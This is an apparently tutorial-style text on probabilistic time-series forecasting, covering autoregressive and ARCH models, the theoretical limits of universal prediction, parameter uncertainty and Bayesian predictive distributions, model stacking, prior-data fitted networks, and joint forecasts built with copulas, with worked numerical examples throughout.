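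Someone who knew the baker's three demand curves exactly could forecast without the sales record, but someone who knew the shop's rule exactly would still need today's demand to forecast tomorrow's. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) sets up the same nesting for series without covariates. It defines $\mathcal{M}_k$ as the set of stationary processes with a memory of at most $k$ steps, so $\mathcal{M}_0$ contains exactly the independent, identically distributed ones.

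Forecasting therefore generalises what regression estimates, but it does not serve all of regression's purposes or keep all of its guarantees. The children in Klein's malnutrition data have no natural order, and Klein wanted to know how the risk varies with age, not to forecast the next child. A method proven to work for independent cases may fail when the cases depend on each other.

### An autoregression

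Take the series

$$Y_{t+1} = 0.8\,Y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}, \qquad \varepsilon_{t+1} \sim N(0,1),$$

and suppose that its last value was 5. Regressing each value on the one before would, with enough data, recover the slope of 0.8 and the residual variance of 1, and so the forecast $N(4.0,\,1)$ for the next value. Applying the rule $h$ times gives

$$Y_{T+h} \mid Y_T = 5 \;\sim\; N\!\left(0.8^h \times 5,\ \frac{1 - 0.64^h}{1 - 0.64}\right).$$

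| Steps ahead | Mean | Variance | Chance of a positive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 99.997% |
| 2 | 3.2 | 1.64 | 99.4% |
| 5 | 1.64 | 2.48 | 85% |
| 10 | 0.54 | 2.75 | 63% |
| Far ahead | 0 | 2.78 | 50% |

The last row is the right forecast for somebody who knows how the series behaves but has seen none of its values. Climate scientists call it the climatological distribution and often estimate it from the past 30 years. Tippett's example is the summer temperature in Trieste, which had a mean of 23.7 °C and a standard deviation of 1.1 °C between 1980 and 2009. Under the climatological distribution, cool, average and warm summers each have a one-third chance. In Tippett's illustrations, a forecast with modest skill raises the chance of a warm summer to 48.7%, and one with high skill to 73.1%.

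Each row of the table also describes a regression of the series on its own value $h$ steps earlier. When a covariate and a response have a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the variance of the response given the covariate is $(1-\rho^2)\,\sigma_y^2$. Values of this series that are $h$ steps apart have correlation $0.8^h$, which is 0.33 at five steps. Regressing each value on the one five steps earlier therefore gives a slope of 0.33 and a residual variance of $(1 - 0.33^2) \times 2.78 = 2.48$, as in the table. The history explains less of the response as the horizon grows.

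Entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, quantifies that loss. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) defines the forecastability of a series as the amount by which knowing the history lowers the entropy of a future value. One step ahead, forecastability is at most the entropy of the value with no history minus the entropy rate, the uncertainty that remains when the whole past is known. For normal distributions, lowering the entropy by one bit halves the standard deviation. In the autoregression, knowing the history lowers the entropy by 0.74 bits one step ahead and 0.08 bits five steps ahead.

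### History that affects only the spread

The autoregression, like the shop's rule, has the same one-step spread whatever the last value was. The economist Robert Engle wanted a model in which the spread could change too, because economic forecasters had found that large errors tend to follow large errors. Engle (1982), in *Autoregressive Conditional Heteroscedasticity with Estimates of the Variance of United Kingdom Inflation*, proposed the ARCH model. A simple version is

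$$Y_{t+1} \mid Y_t \;\sim\; N(0,\ 0.5 + 0.5\,Y_t^2).$$

The next value has variance 0.5 after a value of 0, and variance $0.5 + 0.5 \times 9 = 5.0$ after a value of 3. The mean forecast is 0 whatever the last value was, but the chance that the next value lies more than 2 units from zero is 0.5% after a 0 and 37% after a 3.

Successive values are uncorrelated but not independent. Regressing each value on the previous one gives a slope of zero, but regressing each *squared* value on the previous squared value gives an intercept of 0.5 and a slope of 0.5. A forecaster who looked only at correlations between the values would miss this dependence and conclude that the history is useless. Engle's test for the effect therefore looks for autocorrelation in the squared residuals of an ordinary regression.

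Without any history, the variance is $0.5/(1-0.5) = 1$, but the distribution is not normal. Engle's formula gives an average fourth power of 9, compared with 3 for a normal distribution with the same variance. Extreme values are therefore much more common than in a normal distribution, even though every one-step forecast is normal. Engle pointed out that statisticians usually try to limit the influence of outliers, but that outliers cluster, which makes it possible to predict when they are likely.

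ARCH is a location-and-scale regression with past values as covariates. Engle's general version lets the mean depend on past outcomes and outside variables, while the variance depends on past errors. Fitted to British inflation, it gave variances that rose substantially in the 1970s. Engle acknowledged that an ARCH effect may stand in for a variable the forecaster left out or for a structural change, in which case it would be better to find the variable or the change. If rail strikes caused a run of erratic days at the shop, a shopkeeper with the strike calendar would not need to infer the spread from recent errors.

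### Sliding windows

Most software turns forecasting into regression by sliding a window of fixed length along the series. With the series 3, 5, 4, 6, 7, 5 and a window of two, each pair of neighbours becomes a row of covariates, and the value after the pair becomes the response.

| Covariates | Response |
|---|---|
| 3, 5 | 4 |
| 5, 4 | 6 |
| 4, 6 | 7 |
| 6, 7 | 5 |
| 7, 5 | to be forecast |

Any regression method can then learn from the first four rows and predict the response in the fifth. *Forecasting using regression*, from the documentation of the open-source Python time series library aeon, does this with a standard series of 144 airline passenger counts. A window of 50 gives 94 training rows. Linear regression forecasts 464 for the next value, and a method that combines many regression trees forecasts 413. Both forecasts are single numbers, but a method that estimates a distribution,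 such as quantile regression, can produce a predictive distribution from the same rows.

For longer horizons, aeon offers two procedures. The direct one trains a separate regression for each horizon $h$, using the value $h$ steps after the window as the response. The iterative one trains a single one-step regression and appends each forecast to the series as if it had been observed before making the next.

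When the aim is a distribution, the iterative procedure has to carry the whole distribution forward, usually by drawing many possible next values and continuing from each. In the ARCH example, suppose the last value was 3. The next value then has a mean of zero and an average square of 5.0, so the variance two steps ahead is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 5.0 = 3.0$. A forecaster who appends only the point forecast, 0, and applies the rule again gets a variance of 0.5, which is six times too small. The direct procedure avoids this problem, but it gives the distribution of each future value separately, without the dependence between them.

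### Why the rows are not ordinary regression data

The table of windows looks like the baker's table, but its rows come from a single path, and neighbouring rows share most of their numbers. With a window of 50, they share 49 of 50 covariates. When the one-step model is right, this overlap does not make the slope of the autoregression harder to estimate. The slope's standard error is about $0.6/\sqrt{n}$, the same as for $n$ independent rows with the same spread of covariates, because the errors $\varepsilon$ are independent even though the values are not. The long-run mean is harder to estimate, and 900 values of this series estimate it no more precisely than 100 independent values would. In a direct regression for five steps ahead, neighbouring errors contain some of the same disturbances, so the usual standard errors are too small.

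A single path may also not show the whole process. Suppose a factory buys one machine from a warehouse where half the machines make about 10 items a day and half make about 20. However long the factory records that machine's output, it will not learn what the other half of the warehouse is like. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025) notes that learning the full description of such a process requires several separate sequences. This seldom matters for forecasting, because the factory only has to predict the output of the machine it owns. More generally, Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz (1998) point out in *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series* that one can treat a stationary series of this kind as a mixture of simpler ones, and that forecasting requires learning only the one in progress.

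Forecasters must also choose how much of the past to condition on. With 1,000 observations of a yes-or-no series and a window of three, there are eight possible patterns, each with about 125 examples if they are equally common. With a window of ten, there are 1,024 patterns and about one example of each. A short window leaves out relevant history, while a long one leaves too few matching cases unless the forecaster assumes some relationship between the patterns. Linear regression on 50 past values assumes that each value has a single coefficient, whatever the pattern.

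For some series no fixed window is long enough. *On Sequential Estimation and Prediction for Discrete Time Series*, a survey by Morvai and Weiss (2007), gives an example with three hidden states. State 0 always leads to state 1, and state 1 to state 2, which leads back to 0 or to 1 with equal probability. The observer records a 1 when the state is 0, and a 0 otherwise. If an odd number of zeros has followed the last 1, the next value is certain to be 0. If a positive even number has, the next value is 1 with probability one half. A window that contains only zeros doesn't show whether the number since the last 1 is odd or even. With a window of ten this happens about 4% of the time, so a fixed window is wrong in principle here but loses little accuracy, while a forecaster who looks back as far as the last 1 loses none.

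Covariates from outside the series raise a different problem. Past values are always available when the forecaster needs them, but future prices or weather may not be. Suppose the baker wants a forecast for a day the cruise timetable does not yet cover, and thinks zero, one and two ships equally likely. The right forecast is a mixture of the three conditional distributions, weighted by the probability of each number of ships:

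$$P(Y \le y \mid I_T) = \sum_{x} P(X = x \mid I_T)\; P(Y \le y \mid X = x).$$

With the normal distributions fitted earlier, the forecast has a standard deviation of 38 pies. Putting the expected number of ships, one, into the regression gives a standard deviation of only 18, because it treats a forecast of the covariate as a known value. The resulting 90% interval, from 110 to 170 pies, would contain the outcome only 46% of the time, even though the regression is correct in both calculations.

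Finally, the relation between past and future may drift. Regression treats all rows alike, whereas in forecasting the row of interest is always later than every row in the training data. Suppose that the shop's usual level of demand is not fixed at 500, but moves each day by a random step with a standard deviation of 2, while demand scatters around that level with a standard deviation of 20. The best estimate of today's level then gives today's demand a weight of 9.5%, yesterday's 8.6%, and so on, with weights shrinking by the same proportion each day. However long the record, the shopkeeper can't learn the current level to within a standard deviation of less than about 6 units, which is roughly the precision that ten days would give if the level stood still. A method called the Kalman filter computes such weights. aeon includes a version that applies the same idea to the regression coefficients,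 with one setting for the noise in the data and another for how fast the coefficients change. (Sudden breaks are harder to handle, because old data may then mislead the forecaster until enough new data arrive.)

### What a forecaster can learn from one series

The autoregression and the ARCH model each have a formula with a few unknown numbers. Mathematicians have also asked how well a forecaster could do with one long series and no formula. They usually assume that the series is stationary, meaning that each pattern's probability is the same at every date, and ergodic, meaning that the long-run frequency of each pattern along a single path equals its probability. Somebody with an endless record could therefore learn the probability of every finite pattern. In 1975 the information theorist Thomas Cover asked whether one could learn these probabilities fast enough to forecast, and split the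 problem into two questions about series of zeros and ones.

In one question, the day to be forecast stays fixed, and the forecaster receives more and more of the past that led up to it. Cover asked whether some method always converges to the probability of a 1 given the entire infinite past. Donald Ornstein showed in 1978 that one does. Morvai and Weiss describe a simpler method, from Gusztáv Morvai's doctoral thesis:

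1. Take the latest value, find the last earlier time it occurred, and note the value that came next.
2. Lengthen the pattern so that it reaches back to that earlier occurrence, find the last earlier time the longer pattern occurred, and again note what came next.
3. Continue for as long as the record allows, and use the average of the noted values as the estimate.

In 1992, Paul Algoet extended Ornstein's result to series of real numbers, where the estimate is a whole distribution. Methods this general need enormous amounts of data. Morvai, Yakowitz and Algoet (1997), in *Weakly Convergent Nonparametric Forecasting of Stationary Time Series*, report that for the simpler method, the record length needed to collect $k$ values grows like a tower of exponents whose height increases with $k$. A tower of four 2s is 65,536, and a tower of five has 19,729 digits. As far as they knew, nobody had applied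 any of these methods to real or simulated data.

Cover's other question matches what forecasters do. A forecaster issues a probability every day as the record grows, and Cover asked whether any method makes the error, the gap between that probability and the true conditional probability, shrink to zero for every stationary ergodic series. David Bailey proved in a 1976 thesis that no method does. Boris Ryabko found a simpler argument in 1988, and Györfi and colleagues published a short full proof. For any forecasting method, there is a stationary ergodic series of zeros and ones for which, with probability at least 1/8, the error is at least 1/4 infinitely often.

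In the proof, an imagined opponent knows the forecaster's method and designs a series to defeat it. A hidden counter starts at 0 and moves to 1 and then 2. After that, a fair coin decides each day whether it climbs one level or falls back to 0. The forecaster sees only the level's label, which is 0 or 1. Levels 0 and 1 have label 0, even levels from 2 upwards have label 1, and the opponent chooses the labels of odd levels from 3 upwards.

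Consider the day on which the counter first reaches level 4. Tomorrow it will be at level 5 or back at 0. If level 5 has the label 1, the chance of observing a 1 tomorrow is one half, and if it has the label 0, the chance is zero. The record contains no clue, because the counter has never been at level 5. The opponent works out which forecasts the method would issue at this moment. If they are more often 1/4 or above, the opponent labels the level 0, and otherwise 1. Either way, the forecast is off by at least 1/4 in at least half of the cases. The opponent then does the same for levels 7, 9 and so on. (The 1/8 is half of 1/4, the probability that the counter is at level 0 when the record begins.)

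Cover's two questions have different answers because a growing record eventually settles the probability for one fixed day, while a forecaster moving through time keeps meeting situations with no precedent, although these become rare. The counter spends a fraction $2^{-j}$ of its time at level $j$, so it is at level 20 on about one day in a million. For series with finitely many possible values, Ryabko's 1988 paper therefore also gives a single predictor whose error, averaged over time, goes to zero for every stationary series. *Nonparametric sequential prediction for stationary processes* (2011) constructs a single scheme that does the same for real-valued series whose values do not have extremely heavy tails.

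Morvai (2003), in *Guessing the Output of a Stationary Binary Time Series*, interprets the negative result in terms of a weather forecaster, whose probability of rain will be badly wrong infinitely often in some stationary climate. If the forecaster may skip some days, there is a method whose errors shrink to zero on the days it selects, but the gaps between those days grow as fast as the towers above.

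Even the methods that succeed on average learn slowly. One scheme in Morvai and Weiss's survey finds earlier occurrences of the most recent few values and averages what followed them. To guarantee convergence, the pattern can be no longer than a tenth of the base-2 logarithm of the number of observations. With a million observations of a yes-or-no series, the scheme conditions on only one past value, and conditioning on three takes about a billion observations. If we know that a series is a first-order autoregression, 100 observations are enough to estimate a coefficient near 0.8 with a standard error of 0.06. Morvai and colleagues conclude that the speed of learning cannot be bounded without prior information that narrows the class of possible series. The usual assumption is that dependence on the distant past fades quickly enough, but they say there is essentially no way to test it.

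Guarantees for regression on independent cases don't extend to every stationary ergodic series. The partitioning estimate, a standard regression method, divides the range of the covariate into cells and averages the responses in each cell. It converges to the true conditional mean for independent cases, and for series whose dependence fades fast enough. But Györfi and colleagues constructed a stationary ergodic series, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, on which it fails. With probability at least one half, the estimate misses the conditional mean by 0.5 or more infinitely often, because the current value keeps landing in cells that contain no earlier values to average.

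Forecasters rarely believe that their series is exactly stationary or has a finite memory, but they hope that some process of that kind would forecast it well enough. Ryabko and Ryabko (2015), in *Predicting the outcomes of every process for which an asymptotically accurate stationary...*, show that no single method succeeds on every series that some stationary ergodic process predicts well. For any fixed sequence of zeros and ones, they construct a stationary process whose forecasts of it become ever more accurate, so such a method would have to succeed on every binary sequence. This is impossible because, for any method, there is a sequence whose actual next value the method always gives a probability of one half or less. A universal method does exist if the comparison is only with processes that have finite memory or finitely many hidden states. A forecaster can therefore have a guarantee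 of succeeding whenever some finite-memory model predicts the series well, even if the series does not follow such a model.

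## Allowing for parameters that are only estimated

The forecasts for the autoregression used a known coefficient of 0.8. If the forecaster instead estimates it from 100 observations, the estimate has a standard error of 0.06. After a value of 5, the estimation error typically shifts the forecast mean by about 0.3, so the difference between the forecast mean and the next value has a variance of about $1 + 25 \times 0.06^2 = 1.09$. The fitted distribution has a variance of 1, so it is slightly too narrow even though the model is correct and the estimate is as good as the data allow.

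A plug-in distribution is a predictive distribution computed as if the estimated parameters were the true ones. Software often produces one by default. The resulting error is small when the record is long but can be large when it is short.

### Five days of records

Suppose the shopkeeper opens a second branch. Experience at the first suggests that daily demand is normal with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 20, but the new branch's mean $\mu$ is unknown, and the only evidence is $n = 5$ days of demand averaging $\bar{x} = 500$. The best-fitting distribution is $N(500, 20^2)$, and its 95% interval runs from 461 to 539.

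Two errors separate tomorrow's demand from 500. Demand scatters around $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$, and the five-day average misses $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2/5$. The errors are independent, so

$$Y - \bar{x} \sim N\!\left(0,\ \sigma^2\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{n}\right)\right).$$

The standard deviation of the gap is 21.9, and over many such branches the plug-in intervals contain the next day's demand only 92.6% of the time. Multiplying the variance by $1 + 1/n = 1.2$ widens the interval to 457 to 543 and restores 95% coverage. The error in the miss rate is proportionally larger for wider intervals, so a plug-in interval meant to miss once in 1,000 days misses 2.7 times on average.

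The Kullback–Leibler (KL) loss compares whole distributions. It is the average of $\log\,[p(y)/\hat{p}(y)]$ over outcomes from the true density $p$, where $\hat{p}$ is the forecast density. For a normal forecast centred at $\bar{x}$ with variance $c\,\sigma^2$, its expected value is

$$\tfrac12\left[\log c + \frac{1 + 1/n}{c} - 1\right].$$

The plug-in has $c = 1$ and an expected loss of $1/(2n) = 0.100$. The loss is lowest at $c = 1 + 1/n$, where it equals $\tfrac12 \log(1 + 1/n) = 0.091$. *On the within-family Kullback-Leibler risk in Gaussian Predictive models* (Mukherjee and Johnstone, 2012) gives the same figure, multiplied by the number of quantities, for several quantities at once. Demand has a variance of 400 under the model, but the best forecast has a variance of 480, so the best forecast is not one of the distributions that the model allows.

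If the shopkeeper must also estimate the variance, the predictive distribution of $Y$ is a Student's t distribution with $n - 1$ degrees of freedom, centered at $\bar{x}$ with scale $s\sqrt{1 + 1/n}$, where $s$ is the sample standard deviation (with divisor $n-1$). The table shows how often a plug-in 95% interval from the maximum-likelihood fit contains the next value, and how wide the interval should be.

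| Days of records | Plug-in coverage, variance known | Plug-in coverage, variance estimated | Correct half-width, variance estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.6% | 81.5% | $3.04\,s$ |
| 20 | 94.4% | 92.2% | $2.14\,s$ |
| 100 | 94.9% | 94.5% | $1.99\,s$ |

### Averaging over the parameters

The Bayesian method reaches the same answers by a general route. The forecaster starts with a prior $\pi(\theta)$, a probability distribution for the unknown parameters, and updates it with the data $x$ to a posterior $\pi(\theta \mid x)$. The posterior predictive distribution averages the model's distributions over the posterior:

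$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid \theta)\,\pi(\theta \mid x)\,d\theta.$$

By the law of total variance, the variance of the predictive distribution is the model's variance, averaged over plausible parameter values, plus the variance of the model's mean across those values. For the new branch, a flat prior on $\mu$ gives the predictive distribution $N(\bar{x},\ 1.2\,\sigma^2)$.

In 1975 John Aitchison proved two results about this average, both restated in *Improved minimax predictive densities under Kullback–Leibler loss* (George, Liang and Xu, 2006). For any prior, no other forecast has a lower KL loss on average over that prior. For a normal mean, the flat-prior forecast has a lower expected KL loss than the plug-in whatever the true mean is, 0.091 against 0.100 here. To see why the first result holds, suppose we draw a mean from the prior, then a five-day record, then the next day's demand.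 Among all the draws that produce the same record, the next day's demand follows exactly the posterior predictive distribution, so no other forecast can have a lower expected loss.

When the forecaster has three or more normal quantities to predict, some forecasting rules beat the flat prior whatever the true means are, though none does with only one or two. Brown, George and Xu (2008), in *Admissible predictive density estimation*, prove that every rule that can't be beaten in this way is a posterior predictive distribution for some prior, possibly one that, like the flat prior, doesn't integrate to 1. The better priors pull the estimates towards a common point. Suppose the branch sells many products, each with five days of records, and their true means typically differ by about 9 units from guesses the shopkeeper made in advance. By Mukherjee and Johnstone's formula for large numbers of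 products, pulling the averages towards the guesses and adjusting the spread to match cuts the loss per product from 0.091 to about 0.048, a much larger gain than widening the plug-in gives. Takanashi and McAlinn (2026), in *An Entropy-Energy Identity for Predictive Kullback-Leibler Regret in Infinitely Divisible Location Models*, show that the threshold of three also holds for many non-normal distributions with finite variance, while for the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution two quantities are enough.

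### Geisser's case for predicting what can be observed

Geisser (1975), in *Predictivism and Sample Reuse*, argued that statisticians were wrong to end most analyses with statements about parameters, which are often artificial constructs that nobody will ever observe. Nobody can show such a statement to be wrong, but a client can test a prediction by waiting for the outcome or by holding back part of the data without telling the statistician. Geisser saw the predictive distribution as the end product of the analysis, and "everything else is a summary of one kind or another". *Prediction isn't everything, but everything is prediction* (2024) similarly argues that students should learn to see the posterior as a step towards the posterior predictive distribution.

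Geisser's worked example concerns lifetimes. Suppose that lifetimes follow an exponential distribution and that five lamps have lasted 100 hours on average. The table gives the chance that the next lamp lasts more than 500 hours under the best-fitting exponential and under three posterior predictive distributions. It also repeats the calculation for 100 lamps with the same average.

| Forecast | After 5 lamps | After 100 lamps |
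|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| Vague prior | 3.1% | 0.76% |
| Prior expecting 100 hours | 1.3% | 0.72% |
| Prior expecting 200 hours | 2.9% | 0.79% |

With five lamps, the plug-in forecast understates the chance by a factor of two to five, depending on the prior, but with 100 lamps all four forecasts nearly agree. Geisser advised choosing a prior by deciding, before seeing any data, what mean and variance to expect for a lamp's lifetime, and then working back to the prior for the parameter. People who sell lamps can say something sensible about lifetimes, but probably not about the distribution of a failure rate.

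*Predictive Distributions in Statistics* (2026), a statistician's online notebook, is more sceptical. It doubts that a prior really describes anybody's initial uncertainty, and adds that the plug-in also converges to the truth when the estimates do, and that the extra spread before then may not be correct. In the examples above the extra spread is correct, and we can show this without a prior. The distribution of $Y - \bar{x}$ does not depend on $\mu$, and Geisser uses this to derive the normal interval. Similarly, the probability that a new lamp outlasts five times the average of five earlier ones is exactly 1/32 (the 3.1% in the table), whatever the true mean. Many models have no such quantity, whose distribution does not depend on the unknown parameters. In those models the extra spread depends on the prior, and a forecaster with a badly wrong prior could do worse than the plug-in.

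Averaging over parameters also does not correct a wrong model. If lamps wear out with age, all four forecasts will converge to the same wrong exponential curve as the records grow.

### Averaging over models

A forecaster with several candidate models $M_1, \dots, M_K$ can treat the choice of model as one more unknown. Bayesian model averaging gives

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(M_k \mid x)\;p(y \mid M_k, x),$$

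where the weight $p(M_k \mid x)$ is proportional to the model's prior probability times the density it gave to the data. That density equals the product of the densities that the model gave to each observation in turn, forecasting from the earlier ones. A model therefore earns weight through its forecasting record, including its first few forecasts, which rest almost entirely on its prior.

This makes the weights sensitive to the prior. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a parameter probably lies between −1 and 1, and its prior is normal with a standard deviation of 10. Raising the standard deviation to 1,000 barely changes the model's forecasts once it has data, but divides the model's posterior odds by about 100. If the model had even odds against a rival, its weight would fall from 50% to about 1%.

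If one of the candidates is true and the priors are sensible, model averaging is the right method for the same reason as in Aitchison's first result. Usually, though, none of them is true. Statisticians call the problem M-open when they know that the true model is missing from the list and can't write it down. As data accumulate, model averaging then shifts all its weight to the candidate closest to the truth in KL divergence.

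Suppose demand is $N(480, 10^2)$ on 60% of days and $N(520, 10^2)$ on the other 40%, when there is a market nearby that the shopkeeper has never noticed. The shopkeeper considers two models, one in which demand is always $N(480, 10^2)$ and one in which it is always $N(520, 10^2)$. The odds in favour of the lower model grow by a factor of about 5 per day (geometric average), so after a year that model has practically all the weight. The averaged forecast then gives demand above 510 a 0.13% chance, although it happens on about a third of days.

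Stacking chooses the weights by how well the combination predicts. In Yao and colleagues' version, the weights $w_k$, which can't be negative and must sum to 1, maximise

$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\; p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k),$$

where $y_{-i}$ is the data without observation $i$. Leaving each observation out stops a model from getting credit for data it has already seen. For a time series, a forecaster can score one-step-ahead forecasts instead. In the market example, a year of records gives weights close to 60% and 40%, and the stacked forecast is nearly perfect.

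That example favors stacking because the truth is a mixture of the two candidates. In general, stacking finds the best weighted average of the candidate models, which may still be poor. Yao and colleagues prefer to build one larger model that contains the candidates as special cases, and they treat stacking as the practical alternative. A shopkeeper who found out about the market would do better to add it as a covariate, for the same reason that Ann and Ben do better by sharing their information than by pooling their forecasts.

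The stacking weights are also estimated, so they are uncertain too. Wadsworth and Niemi therefore start with a prior distribution over the weights, which can favour equal weights, and update it using the score of the combined forecast. For time series, they also discount past scores by 2% per time step, so a weekly forecast from a year ago counts about a third as much as the latest. In forecasts of the 2023–24 US influenza season, this method outperformed both equal weights and model averaging.

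The M-open problem also arises when a language model writes the candidate models. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect any of these models to be true, and replaces the usual weights with stacking weights.

### Networks that do the averaging in advance

The integral over parameters rarely has a formula. The usual substitute is to draw thousands of parameter values from the posterior by simulation, and to start again for every new dataset. Prior-data fitted networks, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022, do the expensive work once, before the user's data exist. TabPFN is the best-known example. Training repeats these steps many times:

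1. Draw a data-generating mechanism $\phi$ at random from a prior, and use it to generate a synthetic table.
2. Give the network most of the rows complete, as the data $D$, and the remaining rows with the response $y$ hidden.
3. Penalise the network by $-\log q(y \mid x, D)$, where $q$ is the density it gives to the hidden response of a row with covariates $x$, and adjust the network to lower the penalty.

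Among all the synthetic tables with the same visible rows, the hidden responses follow the posterior predictive distribution, so a network that minimises the average penalty must output that distribution, even though training never computes a posterior. This is Aitchison's argument used as a training method. If every synthetic table consisted of five normal values with a standard deviation of 20 and a mean that varied widely from table to table, the network would learn to output a distribution centred on the average of the five values, with a standard deviation close to 21.9, without being given the formula. Given a real table, the trained network produces the distribution in one pass.

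The "prior" of such a network is the program that generates the synthetic tables. TabPFN's program draws structural causal models, which compute each variable from others using random functions and noise, and takes the table's columns from those variables. *TabClustPFN* (2026) reports that training used about 130 million such datasets, with interacting covariates, columns of mixed types and noise whose spread varies. According to *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), TabICL's generator also includes relationships learned by decision trees. A TabPFN user therefore relies on a prior that somebody else designed for tables in general, and can't easily replace it with a belief such as "lamps last about 100 hours".

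*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) states that the network matches the exact posterior predictive distribution only with unlimited synthetic tables, a large enough network and successful training. Even then, the prediction is only as good as the fit between the generator and the user's data. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023) points out that training covers tables only up to a limited size, so the theory that a true posterior predictive distribution converges to the right answer as data accumulate doesn't apply to the network.

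The gap can be tested directly. Suppose the network's mean forecast for some row is 500. Draw a simulated response for another row from the network's own predictive distribution, add it to the table, and run the network again. The new mean will differ from 500, but under an exact posterior predictive distribution the average over many such draws must be 500, because a forecaster can't expect to revise a forecast in a particular direction. *PFN-TS* (2026) reports that neither TabPFN nor TabICL satisfies this condition exactly.

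## Several future values and their joint distribution

Every forecast so far has concerned a single future value. A shop that takes one delivery for two days needs a forecast of the two days together. Suppose that demand on each day has a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, that the two demands are jointly normal, and that the shopkeeper wants the delivery to last both days with probability 95%. The total has a mean of 200 and a variance of

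$$\operatorname{Var}(Y_1+Y_2) = 400 + 400 + 2\times 400\,\rho = 800\,(1+\rho),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the days. With no correlation, the 95% quantile of the total is 246.5. With a correlation of 0.8 it is 262.4, although the daily forecasts are identical. A shopkeeper who wrongly assumes independence and stocks 246.5 will run out on 11% of deliveries instead of 5%. Adding the two daily 95% quantiles gives 265.8, which is right only if the days move in perfect step.

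The distribution of each value alone is its marginal distribution, and the distribution of several values together is their joint distribution. Answering many questions requires the joint distribution.

| Question about the two days | No correlation | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% quantile of the total | 246.5 | 262.4 |
| Chance that both days exceed 120 | 2.5% | 9.8% |
| Chance that at least one day exceeds 120 | 29% | 22% |
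| Standard deviation of the change between days | 28.3 | 12.6 |

Assuming independence therefore understates the risk that both days are busy and overstates the risk that at least one is. The expected total is 200 whether or not the days are independent. OTexts' *Prediction intervals for aggregates* likewise explains that adding up mean forecasts gives a good estimate of a total, but that the total's prediction interval depends on the correlations between the forecast errors.

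*When Marginals Match but Structure Fails* (2026) proves that two distributions can have identical marginals while their covariances differ by any amount. The difference can be this large partly because covariance grows with the variance. Two correlations can never differ by more than 2. But some effects don't depend on the units, such as the slope when we regress the second day's demand on the first day's, which is 0.8 in one of our cases and 0 in the other.

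*Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues, 2023) describes a manager of several solar plants who must choose a day ahead which plants to run and how much electricity to promise, and who pays a fine for any shortfall. Suppose two plants must run, each produces an amount distributed like the shop's daily demand, and the fine per missing unit is 20 times the price. The manager should then promise the 5% quantile of the total output, which is 153.5 units for two distant plants with independent weather and 137.6 for two neighbours with a correlation of 0.8. The forecasts for each plant alone are the same in both cases, so the manager can't tell from them that the distant pair is better.

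### Building a joint distribution

Any joint distribution factors into one-step conditional distributions by the chain rule of probability:

$$p(y_{T+1},\dots,y_{T+H} \mid I_T) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} p(y_{T+h} \mid y_{T+1},\dots,y_{T+h-1},\, I_T).$$

In the correlated two-day case, the first day's demand is $N(100, 20^2)$. If the first day's demand is $y_1$, the second day's demand is $N(100 + 0.8\,(y_1-100),\ 12^2)$. The second day's marginal distribution is still $N(100, 20^2)$, because its variance is $0.64 \times 400 + 144 = 400$.

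A model that forecasts one step ahead supplies each factor, so a forecaster can simulate a whole path by drawing one value at a time. For the original shop after a day with demand of 540, we draw tomorrow's demand from $N(524, 16^2)$. If the draw is 538, we then use the shop's rule to draw the following day's demand from $N(522.8, 16^2)$. After 10,000 such paths, the share of paths with some property estimates its probability, whether the property concerns the total, the busiest day or the date the stock runs out. Here the two days' demands have a correlation of 0.51, and the 95% quantile of their total is 1,088, compared with 1,079 if we treated them as independent. OTexts recommends the same procedure for forecasting six months of Australian gas demand.

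Charts of forecasts usually show an interval for each day, which is easy to misread as a range for the whole path. If the values on seven days are independent, the path stays inside all seven daily 90% intervals 48% of the time. Nixtla, which publishes the open-source forecasting library NeuralForecast, recommends daily intervals for dashboards and alerts, and simulated paths for questions about how values might develop over time.

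A model can also forecast the whole path at once. The simplest version outputs the parameters of a multivariate normal distribution, but four weeks of daily values require 28 means, 28 variances and 378 correlations. Neural networks can avoid outputting these parameters by turning random inputs into complete paths.

A third method starts from marginal forecasts that already exist and joins them with a copula, a joint distribution whose marginals are all uniform between 0 and 1. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, use Sklar's theorem, which states that for any joint distribution there is a copula $C$ with

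$$F(y_1,\dots,y_H) = C\big(F_1(y_1),\dots,F_H(y_H)\big),$$

and that $C$ is unique if the marginals are continuous. The copula contains all the dependence, and it stays the same if we measure demand on another increasing scale, such as its logarithm.

Suppose each day's demand is 80 plus an exponential amount with mean 20, as in the newsvendor examples. To join two such days with a normal copula, the forecaster draws two standard normal values with correlation 0.8, say 1.0 and 0.5. These convert to the probabilities 0.841 and 0.691, and the corresponding quantiles of daily demand are 116.8 and 103.5. To estimate the correlation from past data, the forecaster can find the probability that each day's forecast gave to demand at or below the actual outcome, convert these probabilities to standard normal values, and calculate the correlation between the two days' values.

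The choice of copula matters most in the tails. With this normal copula, if the first day's value exceeds a very high quantile, the chance that the second day's does too falls towards zero as the quantile rises. With a Student's t copula with three degrees of freedom and the same correlation, that chance approaches about 54%. A short record contains too few extreme pairs to show which copula is right.

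### Iterated and direct forecasts

When the one-step model is right, iterating it gives more precise estimates than fitting a direct regression for each horizon. For example, with 100 observations from the autoregression with coefficient 0.8, raising the estimated one-step coefficient to the fifth power gives a five-step coefficient with a standard error of about 0.12. Regressing each value on the one five steps earlier gives a standard error of about 0.17, and this direct method would need about twice as much data to match the iterated one.

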